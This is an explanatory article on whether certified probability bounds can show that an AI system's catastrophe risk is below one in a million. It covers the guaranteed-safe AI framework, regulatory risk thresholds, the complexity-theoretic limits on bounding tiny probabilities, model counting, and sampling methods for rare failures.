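# Can certified probability bounds guarantee catastrophe risks below one in a million?

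## What a certified bound on a tiny probability is, and who needs one

A certified probability bound is a number with a proof that, in a given mathematical model, the probability of a given event is no larger than that number. Some AI researchers want developers to produce such bounds on the probability of serious harm before they deploy powerful AI systems. Someone must also decide how small the bound has to be, and industries whose failures kill people often use limits of one in a million or lower. A bound can be correct and still be far too large to show that a system meets such a limit.

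### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the main statement of the idea. It defines a guaranteed safe system in terms of three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its environment. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes count as harm and how probable they may be. The verifier is the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can only prove things about the system's inputs and outputs, not about the harm those outputs might cause.

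In their appendix, a policy π is a rule that picks an action from past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". When the value is a probability of harm, the natural permissible set runs from 0 to the largest probability that the specification allows.

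Verifiers differ in what they deliver, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever, which gives no figure to compare with a threshold on the day the computation stops. The authors place strong guarantees at the top three levels:

- Level 8 adds a non-asymptotic convergence bound, a formula for how much of the state space the verifier has left uncovered after a finite run.
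- Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure: the true probability is less than or equal to the verifier's figure.
- Level 10 is a level 9 result with a proof short enough for humans to read, understand and check.

A tiny threshold is hard to meet at level 8, because a verifier with no information about the uncovered part must assume the worst there. The uncovered part must therefore itself have a probability below one in a million. Level 9 matters most here. The authors consider it sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no human could follow.

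### A small example

Suppose an AI system fills a chemical tank, and harm means an overflow during one filling. The system stops the pump when a sensor reports a full tank. If the pump keeps running, a separate float valve should close the inlet. In the world model, the sensor fails with probability 1 in 10,000. The valve sticks with probability 1 in 1,000 if a human operator chose fast filling and 1 in 10,000 if the operator chose slow. The two failures are independent, and an overflow requires both.

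The model assigns no probabilities to the operator's choice, which is called nondeterminism, so a guarantee must hold whatever the operator chooses. The bound must therefore use the worse figure, 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate. The verifier then checks the specification against every behaviour in a permitted set. Adding a behaviour to that set can raise the worst-case probability but never lower it.

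A simple verifier uses only the fact that an overflow requires a sensor failure, so the probability of overflow is at most 10⁻⁴. This is a sound upper bound, a computed number proven to be no smaller than the true probability in the model. Its looseness ratio, the bound divided by the true probability, is 1,000. A more careful verifier also proves that the valve sticks at most 1 time in 200 whichever choice the operator makes, which lowers the bound to 10⁻⁴ × 1/200 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the looseness ratio to 5. For the same tank, the first bound fails a threshold of one in a million and the second passes.

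Only relative accuracy is useful for probabilities this small. The lazy bound exceeds the true value by slightly less than 0.0001, but its relative error, which is that gap divided by the true value, is 999, compared with 4 for the careful bound. A procedure with an absolute error of at most 0.001 is useful for estimating a probability of 0.3, but it can't distinguish 10⁻⁷ from 10⁻⁴.

The careful verifier can write down its argument in a few lines, stating that both parts must fail and giving the limit for each and the product of the limits. This record is called a certificate. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), asks for records that let an algorithm check an answer, with the algorithm simple enough for people to verify by hand. An opaque AI system could then do the hard work of finding the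 proof without anyone having to trust it. Certificates also suit parties who do not trust each other, because a regulator or a rival state can run the checker itself.

### How much looseness a threshold permits

Write *p* for the true probability in the model, *B* for the sound upper bound and *T* for the threshold. Soundness gives *p* ≤ *B*, and passing requires *B* ≤ *T*. The system therefore passes whenever the looseness ratio *B*/*p* is no larger than *T*/*p*. Nobody needs to know *p* precisely, and no lower bound is necessary. For a threshold of one in a million:

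| True probability in the model | Largest looseness ratio that still passes |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | none; every sound bound fails |

So a very loose bound can still be good enough if the system is much safer than it has to be. Designers can try to create that margin by adding safeguards, but the verifier must account for them. A second independent float valve on the tank would cut the true probability about a thousandfold. But the lazy verifier, which looks only at the sensor, would still report 10⁻⁴, so its looseness ratio would rise from a thousand to about a million.

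A failed check is ambiguous because *p* is unknown in any realistic model. An upper bound of 10⁻⁴ might mean that the system is dangerous, or that it is safe but the proof is poor. A proven lower bound above the threshold would show that the risk is too high. Without one, the developer can only look for a better argument or change the design.

Some bounds require no probability calculation. If an overflow pipe can carry away more liquid than the pump can deliver, and the model does not allow the pipe to block, then no sequence of events in the model floods the floor. The verifier proves this as a logical statement and reports a bound of 0, which Dalrymple and colleagues include in level 9. Their examples of modest goals include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. The bound of 0 applies only within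 the world model, and a real pipe can block. Dalrymple has written that in practice nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unfortunate coincidence cannot cause a catastrophe, so he also wants probabilistic bounds.

### Where the tiny thresholds come from

The guaranteed-safe literature provides a framework but no numerical threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to determine the acceptable risk, and they argue that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants or medical devices should meet standards at least as strict. Dalrymple's thesis writes the limit as "*p*%" and describes plans to fund social scientists to develop ways for stakeholders to set acceptable risk thresholds.

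The numbers come from older industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a 1988 US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. They also report that the UK nuclear industry treats the risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. Many regulators use one in a million per year as the limit for an individual's risk of death. Koessler and colleagues suspect that regulators agree on this limit because most of them reviewed and copied what others already had. One in a million is therefore a long-used convention that nobody derived from the features of AI.

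The most specific figure for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, he said the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". In February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he compared AI with European nuclear plants, which he said must keep their failure risk below one in ten million per year. He put the AI industry "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That factor fits an extinction risk of 10 to 50 percent compared with a limit of one in 100 million; compared with the nuclear limit, it would be ten times smaller. The limits are also annual, while the percentages in Mint's report have no stated period. Tanit Koch, describing Russell's proposal in a column, gives one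 in a million a year for a nuclear meltdown. These figures are useful for showing the size of the gap, but a verifier would need something more exact.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and another co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, wants companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent system, PC Gamer reported. The name refers to Arthur Compton's safety calculations before the first nuclear test. Tegmark estimated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). NDTV reported that Russell asked governments at the February 2026 summit to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

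Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about using such numbers. They think estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that a risk threshold should inform a release decision, not determine it. For now, they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model is able to do. The guaranteed-safe proposal is partly a response to the unreliability of risk estimates, since it would replace a contested estimate with a proof from stated assumptions.

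### What the threshold is per

A threshold means little until someone fixes its unit. Suppose a specification allows one chance in a million of catastrophe per deployment, and the system makes 100 million decisions while deployed. The simplest sound argument adds up a bound for each decision. To keep the total at 10⁻⁶, the average bound per decision must be

10⁻⁶ / 10⁸ = 10⁻¹⁴,

one in a hundred trillion. Read the other way, a limit of one in a million per decision gives a total of 100 over the same deployment. An upper bound of 1 or more on a probability is vacuous, because every probability satisfies it. If each decision really carried a one-in-a-million risk independently of the others, a catastrophe would be all but certain.

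Converting familiar limits to the same unit can also change which one is stricter. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ is per flight-hour, while the common limit of 10⁻⁶ is per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system running continuously at the aviation limit would carry a risk of about nine in a million a year, which exceeds the common limit even though 10⁻⁹ looks a thousand times stricter. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless it passes again, which makes each proof easier. Risk still accumulates across renewals, so a daily certificate at one in a million, renewed for ten years, allows a total risk of about one in 270.

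The scope of harm matters in the same way. Koessler and colleagues report that US rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single combined limit of 10⁻⁴, which barely changed the overall strictness. They also separate individual risk from societal risk, the risk that one event kills many people. A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish scattered deaths from a single catastrophe. In a world of eight billion people, a risk of one in a million per person per year could mean either 8,000 scattered deaths every year or a one-in-a-million annual chance that everyone dies at once.

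One must also decide which harms to attribute to the AI system. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the risk it adds. Dalrymple gives a similar example, a specification that limits the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing.

### Sound, and possibly too loose

The most serious doubt concerns the size of the model. In an online discussion of Dalrymple's plan, a commenter argued that model checking, the automated analysis of every behaviour a model allows, could not work here even in principle. Existing tools for neural networks query the network to build a finite table of states and transition probabilities, then analyse the table. A model of the real world has far too many states and actions to fit in such a table. The verifier must either stop when it runs out of computing resources, leaving some cases unexamined,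 or merge similar states and depend on how well it merges them.

Dalrymple agreed with much of this but disagreed on one point. He replied that a verifier can get guaranteed sound bounds in finite time, even for a model with uncountably many states, by using a technique called interval abstraction. The verifier divides the continuum of states into finitely many cells. For each move between cells, it records a range of probabilities wide enough to cover every state in the starting cell, then assumes the worst value in that range. In the tank example, one cell might contain all liquid levels between 90 and 95 centimetres. If the chance of overflow in the next minute is 10⁻⁹ at the bottom of the cell and 10⁻⁵ at the top, the verifier must use 10⁻⁵ for the whole cell. The bound is sound because the ranges cover every state. Smaller cells give a tighter bound but require more computation.

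Dalrymple conceded that the bounds might not be tight enough to justify confidence in the AI system. In that case the system stays in its box, and the project has failed without hurting anyone. He also said he does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He hopes powerful AI will find proofs with more varied steps than one big division into cells, and he regards building the world models from reusable parts as the hard part.

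His reply answers the objection about soundness, but a sound verifier can still be useless. One that always reports a bound of 1 is sound and finishes instantly, but it never approves a system. Dalrymple accepts in his thesis that safety matters little if the safe system is not an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives, and he plans for a backup policy that takes over when the better-performing one fails verification. The backup needs its own bound. The proposal therefore depends on whether verifiers can keep the looseness ratio below *T*/*p* for systems that people would want to use, in models large enough to describe what those systems do.

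## What complexity theory says about computing small probabilities

Complexity theory is the study of how much computing time a problem needs as its size grows. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most theorists believe conjectures which imply that no efficient algorithm can tightly bound the probability of an event in every large model. Efficient algorithms do exist for some models with a helpful structure.

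### Why relative precision is hard

A standard test case has *n* fair coins and a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" that picks out the harmful outcomes. The probability of harm is the number of harmful outcomes divided by 2ⁿ. With 100 coins there are about 10³⁰ outcomes, too many for any computer to check one by one.

The probability is 0 if no outcome satisfies the formula and at least 2⁻ⁿ otherwise. Suppose a verifier always reported a sound upper bound no more than 1,000 times the true probability. It would report 0 if no outcome satisfies the formula and a positive number otherwise, so it would solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any outcome satisfies a given formula. Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate (here, a satisfying outcome) that a computer can check quickly.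 Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for it, and most theorists believe that none exists. The same argument holds with a trillion in place of 1,000.

An efficient verifier that gives loose bounds would be easy to tighten. *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* (Meel, Chakraborty and Akshay, 2023) uses the standard trick of joining independent copies of a formula. If ten copies with separate coins must all hold, the probability is *p*¹⁰. Taking the tenth root of a bound within a factor of 1,000 of *p*¹⁰ gives a bound within a factor of 2 of *p*. So in theory, guaranteeing a bound within a factor of 1,000 is no easier than guaranteeing one within a factor of 2. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* reaches a similar conclusion about several other weakened forms of counting that people use to try to save time.

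Some kinds of formula have very fast satisfiability algorithms, but their probabilities can still be hard to approximate. Roth (1993) showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that even approximately counting satisfying assignments is intractable for most of these kinds.

An example shows why. Each of *N* coins decides whether a machine is on, and the formula forbids certain pairs of machines from running together. Switching every machine off always satisfies the formula. If each machine is replaced with *r* copies that have the same conflicts as the original, a compatible group of *s* machines gives (2ʳ − 1)ˢ satisfying outcomes, because at least one copy of each machine in the group must be on. When *r* is much larger than *N*, the largest compatible groups account for nearly all the outcomes, so an approximate count is enough to determine the size of the largest group. Finding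 that size is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). With still more copies, the same argument shows that it is NP-hard to approximate the count even within a factor of 2 to the power *n*⁰·⁹⁹, where *n* is the total number of coins.

### Marginal and conditional probabilities

Real models often take the form of a Bayesian network, in which a table for each variable gives its probabilities for every setting of the few variables that influence it. A marginal probability is the probability of an event in the network, not conditioned on any observations. Repeated simulation easily estimates any marginal to within an absolute error of 0.01. Guaranteeing a small relative error is hard because it requires deciding whether the probability is nonzero, and Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that this decision is NP-hard.

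A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. According to Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, approximating one "in any sense", including to within an absolute error, is NP-hard even with a single observed variable. The result covers networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

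Conditioning can turn a tiny difference in probability into a large one. Suppose an alarm depends on the flip of a coin *c*. If *c* lands heads, the alarm sounds when a formula over *n* other coins holds. If *c* lands tails, it sounds when *n* + 10 further coins all land heads, which has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁰⁾. Given that the alarm has sounded, the probability that *c* landed heads is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1,024/1,025 otherwise. An estimate of this probability with an error of at most 0.4 would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

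This affects how people should write safety specifications. "The probability of a spill is at most one in a million" is a marginal claim. The conditional claim "Given that the main sensor has failed, the probability of a spill is at most one in a thousand" sets a much looser bound, but it may be harder to check when sensor failures are rare.

### The exact question at one in a million

Checking only whether *p* is at most 10⁻⁶, without computing its value, is also hard. Adding to any formula the requirement that 19 extra coins all land heads divides its probability by 2¹⁹, or 524,288. The new formula has probability at most 10⁻⁶ exactly when the old one has probability at most 0.524. An efficient test for the one-in-a-million threshold would therefore also give an efficient test for a threshold near one half.

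Researchers do not expect such a test to exist. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) explains that deciding whether at least half of all outcomes satisfy a formula is the standard hard problem for a complexity class called PP. An efficient algorithm for this problem could also count the satisfying outcomes exactly, by adjusting the threshold until it found the count. To adjust the threshold, one adds another coin flip and uses the original formula if it lands heads and a second formula of known probability if it lands tails. The same method can change a threshold of 0.5 to 0.524.

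These results also apply to neural networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs for which a network violates a safety property is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the satisfying outcomes of a formula. In the proof, the violating inputs correspond one to one with those outcomes. The share of inputs that violate the property is a probability of harm only if all inputs are equally likely.

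Marzari and colleagues' exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, the method splits the region in two and repeats. On a toy network with 10,201 possible inputs, the method found 8,951 violations, but they say it is infeasible for even moderately large networks. Their faster randomised method gives a lower bound on the share of violations, whereas a safety claim needs an upper bound. Applying the method to safe inputs instead would provide an upper bound on violations, but to guarantee a risk below one in a million, the lower bound on the safe share would have to exceed 0.999999.

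### Limits on short proofs

A developer could avoid the calculation by checking a proof that somebody else found, perhaps with the help of AI, but only if the proof is of manageable length. A formula over *n* coins has probability below 2⁻ⁿ exactly when no outcome satisfies it. If every true statement of the form "this probability is below 2⁻ⁿ" had a short certificate, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. NP would then equal coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" has a short certificate.

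Most theorists believe the two classes differ. If they are right, then in any proof system some harmless models have no short proof of harmlessness, so even a perfect proof-finder would fail on them. The same limit applies to proving that the probability of harm is below one in a million, because a few extra coin flips can add a known harm with a probability so close to the threshold that a single satisfying outcome of the original formula would push the total over it.

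The argument does not show which models lack short proofs, and the theorem does not prevent engineers from choosing designs that have them.

### What a fixed threshold leaves open

These results all depend on cases that require extreme precision. To decide satisfiability with 100 coins, a verifier must distinguish a probability of 0 from one of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. In the exact threshold question, the true probability may differ from the limit by an equally tiny amount. A safety case with a wide margin below the limit doesn't need such precision.

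At a fixed threshold such as 10⁻⁶, a randomised algorithm that can simulate the model can easily tell a probability of 0 from one above the threshold. If the probability is above 10⁻⁶, 14 million independent runs would almost certainly include a harmful one. The number of runs is the same for a hundred coins or a billion, although each run takes longer with more coins. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that a computer can sample some models efficiently but cannot compute their probabilities efficiently, so simulation works even where calculation fails.

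Simulation gives an answer at some confidence level, whereas a proof must leave no chance of error. That requirement can make volumes much harder to bound. When a model's uncertain quantities are continuous, such as temperatures and pressures, the probability of harm is often the volume of a region. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a polytope, a flat-sided body in *n* dimensions, is #P-hard. With Ravi Kannan they then found an efficient randomised algorithm that approximates the volume of any convex body to any chosen relative error. But Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi had shown in 1987 that no efficient deterministic algorithm can do this if its only information about the body comes from testing whether particular points lie inside. For any such algorithm, the ratio between the upper and lower bounds must grow roughly as (*n*/log *n*)ⁿ.

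A weaker version of their result has a short proof. Suppose the algorithm tests whether a million points in a 100-dimensional ball lie in the convex body, and all of them do. The body might be the whole ball, or only the smallest convex body containing those points. A million balls of half the radius, each centred midway between the big ball's centre and one of the points, cover the smaller body. Each has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the big ball's volume, so the smaller body fills less than 10⁻²⁴ of the big ball. A sound upper bound must allow for the whole ball, so if the body is actually the smaller one, the looseness ratio exceeds 10²⁴.

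That limit applies when the algorithm has no access to the model's internals. A verifier normally has the model's full description, and in that case many theorists expect every efficient randomised algorithm to have an efficient deterministic counterpart. If they are right, an efficient deterministic procedure could separate probabilities below 10⁻⁷ from those above 10⁻⁶ in any model that is efficient to simulate. Nobody has proved this conjecture, and an algorithm that is efficient in this sense can still be far too slow to use.

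### Nondeterminism

Simulation only works if the model assigns a probability to everything that can happen, and nondeterministic choices, such as the tank operator's, have none. Suppose an adversary sets all *n* coins in a formula instead of tossing them. The worst-case probability of harm is then 1 if some setting satisfies the formula and 0 if none does. Even distinguishing certain harm from no harm is NP-hard, so allowing a margin doesn't help. Sampling the adversary's choices at random doesn't help either, since only one in 2ⁿ might be harmful.

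Models that mix choices with chance are harder still to analyze. Akmal and Williams describe E-MAJ-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the chosen variables makes a formula hold for most settings of the random ones. They write that for general formulas this problem is essentially intractable, even for an algorithm with free access to an exact counter.

Computing the worst-case probability is hard because models are described compactly, and *n* yes-or-no variables describe 2ⁿ states. If a model is small enough to list state by state, linear programming finds this probability efficiently, even with nondeterminism, such as human choices that have no assigned probabilities. A modeller could make the calculation easier by assigning probabilities to those choices, but the certificate would then depend on those probabilities being right.

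### Lists of failures and networks

Some structures make tiny probabilities easy to bound. Suppose harm occurs when at least one of *m* listed combinations of component failures happens, a structure called disjunctive normal form (DNF). If the components fail independently, the probability of each combination is the product of its components' failure probabilities. Let *S* be the sum of these products. The true probability of harm is at most *S* and at least the probability of the likeliest combination, which is at least *S*/*m*. *S* is therefore an upper bound that exceeds the true probability by a factor of at most *m*, however rare the harm is. With 100 combinations, *S* is guaranteed to meet a threshold of one in a million if the true probability is 10⁻⁸ or less.

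Richard Karp and Michael Luby's algorithm removes most of the remaining looseness. A common version picks a combination with probability proportional to its share of *S*, makes those components fail, and simulates the rest. It then checks whether the chosen combination is the first on the list whose components have all failed. The proportion of runs in which this happens, multiplied by *S*, estimates the true probability. That proportion is at least 1/*m* on average, so the method does not depend on a rare event occurring in the simulation. The estimate has a small relative error at a chosen confidence level. However, the method needs a list of combinations, and converting an ordinary formula into one can produce an exponentially long list.

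A small failure probability can sometimes be estimated even when the list of ways to fail is too long to write down. One example is the probability that a network splits into disconnected parts when each link fails independently with probability *q*. Calculating it exactly is #P-hard, but *A Randomized Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for the All Terminal Network Reliability Problem*, by Karger, gives an efficient algorithm with a small relative error. A cut is the set of links between one group of nodes and the rest, and the network splits when every link in some cut fails. There can be exponentially many cuts, but large ones very rarely fail. Karger proved that a network of *n* nodes has fewer than *n*²ᵃ cuts with at most *a* times as many links as the smallest cut. If a split is likely, the algorithm estimates its probability by simulation. If a split is rare, the algorithm lists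 the small cuts and applies the DNF method to them.

The same reasoning gives a formula that needs no sampling. Cen, Li and Panigrahi (2025), in *Network Unreliability in Almost-Linear Time*, quote it as a coarse bound: if the smallest cut has *k* links, the probability of a split lies between *q*ᵏ and *n*²*q*ᵏ. Consider 100 nodes whose links each fail with probability 1 in 100, and suppose that nobody can split the network by cutting fewer than six links. The probability of a split is then at least 10⁻¹² and at most

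100² × (1/100)⁶ = 10⁻⁸.

The bound may be 10,000 times too high, but it is still well below one in a million. Efficient deterministic algorithms can find the smallest cut. So for this kind of model, a designer can obtain a certificate by adding links.

Cen and colleagues also showed that when splits are rare enough, adding up the failure probabilities of all the cuts gives almost exactly the probability of a split. They used this to build a randomised algorithm that takes barely more time than reading the network. Karger warns that nobody can verify a result from his randomised algorithm, though he also gives a deterministic method for some cases with small failure probabilities. His approach fails for most networks with one-way links, because these can have exponentially many smallest cuts.

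### Bounded clauses and tree-like networks

Many formulas are lists of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of several conditions. Akmal and Williams found, surprisingly, that if no clause has more than a fixed number of conditions, a deterministic algorithm can decide in time proportional to the formula's length whether the formula's probability of holding is at least a fixed threshold.

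The idea is simplest when each clause has two conditions. Each clause then fails with probability 1/4, so 49 clauses with no variables in common all hold with probability (3/4)⁴⁹, which is below one in a million. Finding 49 such clauses is enough to certify the bound. If the formula doesn't contain that many, some set of at most 96 variables includes at least one from every clause. Once those variables are fixed, each remaining clause has at most one condition, and counting is trivial. The 96 variables have about 10²⁹ settings, too many for any computer to try, but the theorem still holds because that number doesn't grow with the formula. Clauses with more conditions need a more complicated argument.

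The result is also fragile. Akmal and Williams proved that when the limit on clause length is four or more conditions, adding a single clause of unlimited length makes the problem at a threshold of one half as hard as the general case. A description of harm could naturally include such a clause, for example "at least one of these thousand components fails".

Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact calculation in a Bayesian network is tractable if each variable has few possible values and the network has low treewidth, a measure of how far its connections are from forming a tree. The calculation then gives the probability itself rather than a bound on it.

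### Counting with a satisfiability solver

Satisfiability solvers often work well on practical formulas, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Larry Stockmeyer showed how to approximate a count by asking a limited number of logical questions, and Meel and colleagues analysed what it would take to check the result. The method uses hash functions, which scatter outcomes over 2ᵐ cells in a random-looking way. Suppose there are *m* such functions, and each harmful outcome shares its cell with no other harmful outcome under at least one of them. Then there are at most *m* × 2ᵐ harmful outcomes, because there are only that many pairs of a function and a cell. Suitable functions exist whenever the number of harmful outcomes is at most 2ᵐ⁻².

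With 100 coins and *m* = 73, this proves a probability of at most

73 × 2⁷³ / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The functions exist if the true probability is at most 2⁻²⁹, about 2 in a billion. So every formula over 100 coins whose probability is that low has a certificate for the one-in-a-million threshold. The certificate consists of 73 functions and a proof that, for each harmful outcome, at least one of the functions puts it in a cell with no other harmful outcome. This is a proof of unsatisfiability, and it might be extremely long. A safety threshold needs only this upper bound, but to certify a two-sided estimate, an auditor must also show that the count is not much lower, which is a harder logical question.

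A program called ApproxMC makes a related idea practical. It adds random parity constraints, such as "an even number of these coins land heads", each of which roughly halves the set of satisfying outcomes. When few enough remain, it counts them and doubles the count once for each constraint. It repeats this process and takes the median of the estimates. Rare events take no longer than common ones, because the solver searches for satisfying outcomes instead of sampling at random until some appear. Meel and colleagues report that such tools handle formulas with several thousand variables in a couple of hours on a laptop.

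Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) made ApproxMC's results checkable in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*. They proved the algorithm's guarantee once in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. For each run, a separate checker verifies the few solver answers the guarantee depends on. The user still has to trust the source of random bits. The work exposed minor flaws in the published analysis and a bug in the solver that its usual random testing could not find.

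ApproxMC solved 1,211 of 1,896 benchmark problems within the time and memory limits. The version that writes certificates solved 1,202, and the checker confirmed 1,018 of these. At the settings Tan and colleagues used, the count is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with probability at least 0.8. That factor is excellent for a tiny threshold, but an error chance of up to one in five is too high. The number of unsatisfiability proofs grows only with the logarithm of the required confidence, so cutting the error chance to one in a million should take roughly 80 proofs per run instead of nine.

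## Sampling and statistical estimation of rare failures

A verifier that cannot calculate the probability of failure can still estimate it by running the model many times and counting the failures. For a threshold of one in a million, this takes millions of runs. Other statistical methods need far fewer, but most of them can miss a whole class of failures and so underestimate the probability.

### The zero-failure bound

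Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−*pn*). If *p* were larger than some number *B*, a clean record would therefore have a probability below exp(−*Bn*). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for *B* gives

*B* = ln(1/δ) / *n*.

After *n* runs without a failure, a tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability *p* is at most *B* = ln(1/δ)/*n*. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

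Extra confidence is cheap because δ enters only through a logarithm. Suppose a cautious regulator counts every wrong bound as a certain catastrophe and requires *B* + δ to stay below 10⁻⁶. If the two get equal shares, the test needs

ln(2,000,000) / (5 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 29 million runs.

Giving δ only 6 percent of the total reduces this to about 18 million.

Like a proof with a loose bound, this test reliably passes only systems that are well below the threshold. A system with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁷ is ten times safer than the threshold requires, yet it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3 million runs and almost a 95 percent chance in 29 million. A tester can plan for this by allowing some failures, but allowing one raises the number of runs needed for 95 percent confidence from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

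The runs must also come from the distribution of situations that the system will face. Dalrymple objects that current evaluations of AI models don't meet this condition, because they sample answers to a finite set of questions. A clean result gives little assurance about other prompts, or about how the model will behave when users build it into larger programs. He would prefer a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition, but sampling can't provide one when the mathematical model doesn't assign probabilities to some choices.

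### Why confidence is weaker than soundness

Unlike a sound upper bound, a 95 percent confidence bound can be wrong. The procedure that produces it gives a wrong bound at most 5 percent of the time, and nothing in a particular result shows whether that bound is wrong.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems whose failure probabilities are all slightly above one in a million. About 50 will complete 3 million runs without a failure and receive certificates, all of which will be false. Each of these systems has about a 5 percent chance of passing, but the chance that a certified system is unsafe depends on how many unsafe systems developers submit.

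Repeated attempts also weaken the result, because a developer who changes and retests the system after each failure gets another chance to pass by luck. With up to 100 attempts, keeping the overall chance of error at 5 percent requires δ = 0.0005 for each, which takes 7.6 million runs per attempt.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. In the tank example with fast filling, a tester could simulate the sensor failure and the stuck valve with probability 1/2 each, instead of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so that a quarter of the runs overflow. Each overflow then gets a weight, its probability in the real model divided by its probability in the altered one:

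(10⁻⁴ / 0.5) × (10⁻³ / 0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁷.

Runs without an overflow count as zero. The average over all runs is about 1/4 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁷, the correct answer. With 1,000 runs, the typical error is about 5 percent. Ordinary sampling would need more than 3 billion runs to be as accurate.

The weights can also supply a sound bound. If a verifier proves that no failing run can have a weight above *W*, then *p* is at most *W*, because *p* is an average of numbers between 0 and *W*. Here every overflow has a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the tank meets the one-in-a-million threshold without any simulation. But proving such a limit requires knowing about every way to fail.

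Importance sampling can underestimate the risk when the tester doesn't know every way the system can fail. Suppose the pressure in a pipe follows a normal distribution, and the pipe cracks if the pressure is more than 5 standard deviations above its mean or more than 4.5 below. The high side has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the low side 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the total is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who knows only about high pressure centres the simulated pressures on the upper limit. The pipe cracks in half the runs, and the estimate settles at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is below one in a million, although the true risk is almost four times that threshold. Each simulated pressure has a probability of only about 10⁻²¹ of reaching the low side, where its weight in the estimate would exceed 10¹⁵, so in practice none ever does.

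Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. The usual check on an estimate is how much the weighted results vary from run to run. They showed that this variation can look acceptable even when the estimate leaves out most of the risk.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the highest liquid level in the tank. One version works as follows:

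1. Run 1,000 simulations and score them.
2. Find the level that only the best 100 reached, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level.
4. Repeat with higher levels until the runs reach failure, then multiply together the fractions that survived.

If a tenth of the samples survive at each of six levels, the estimated probability is one in a million. This estimate requires a few thousand simulations, plus the random changes.

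This method can also miss a route to failure. If harm includes an inlet pipe bursting while the tank is nearly empty, a run heading for a burst gets a low score until the pipe bursts, so step 2 tends to discard it. The copies may also stay too similar to the few survivors they came from. Parulekar and Liu, whose language-model work appears below, note that an idealised form of the method is correct on average, but only if the random changes explore everything above each level.

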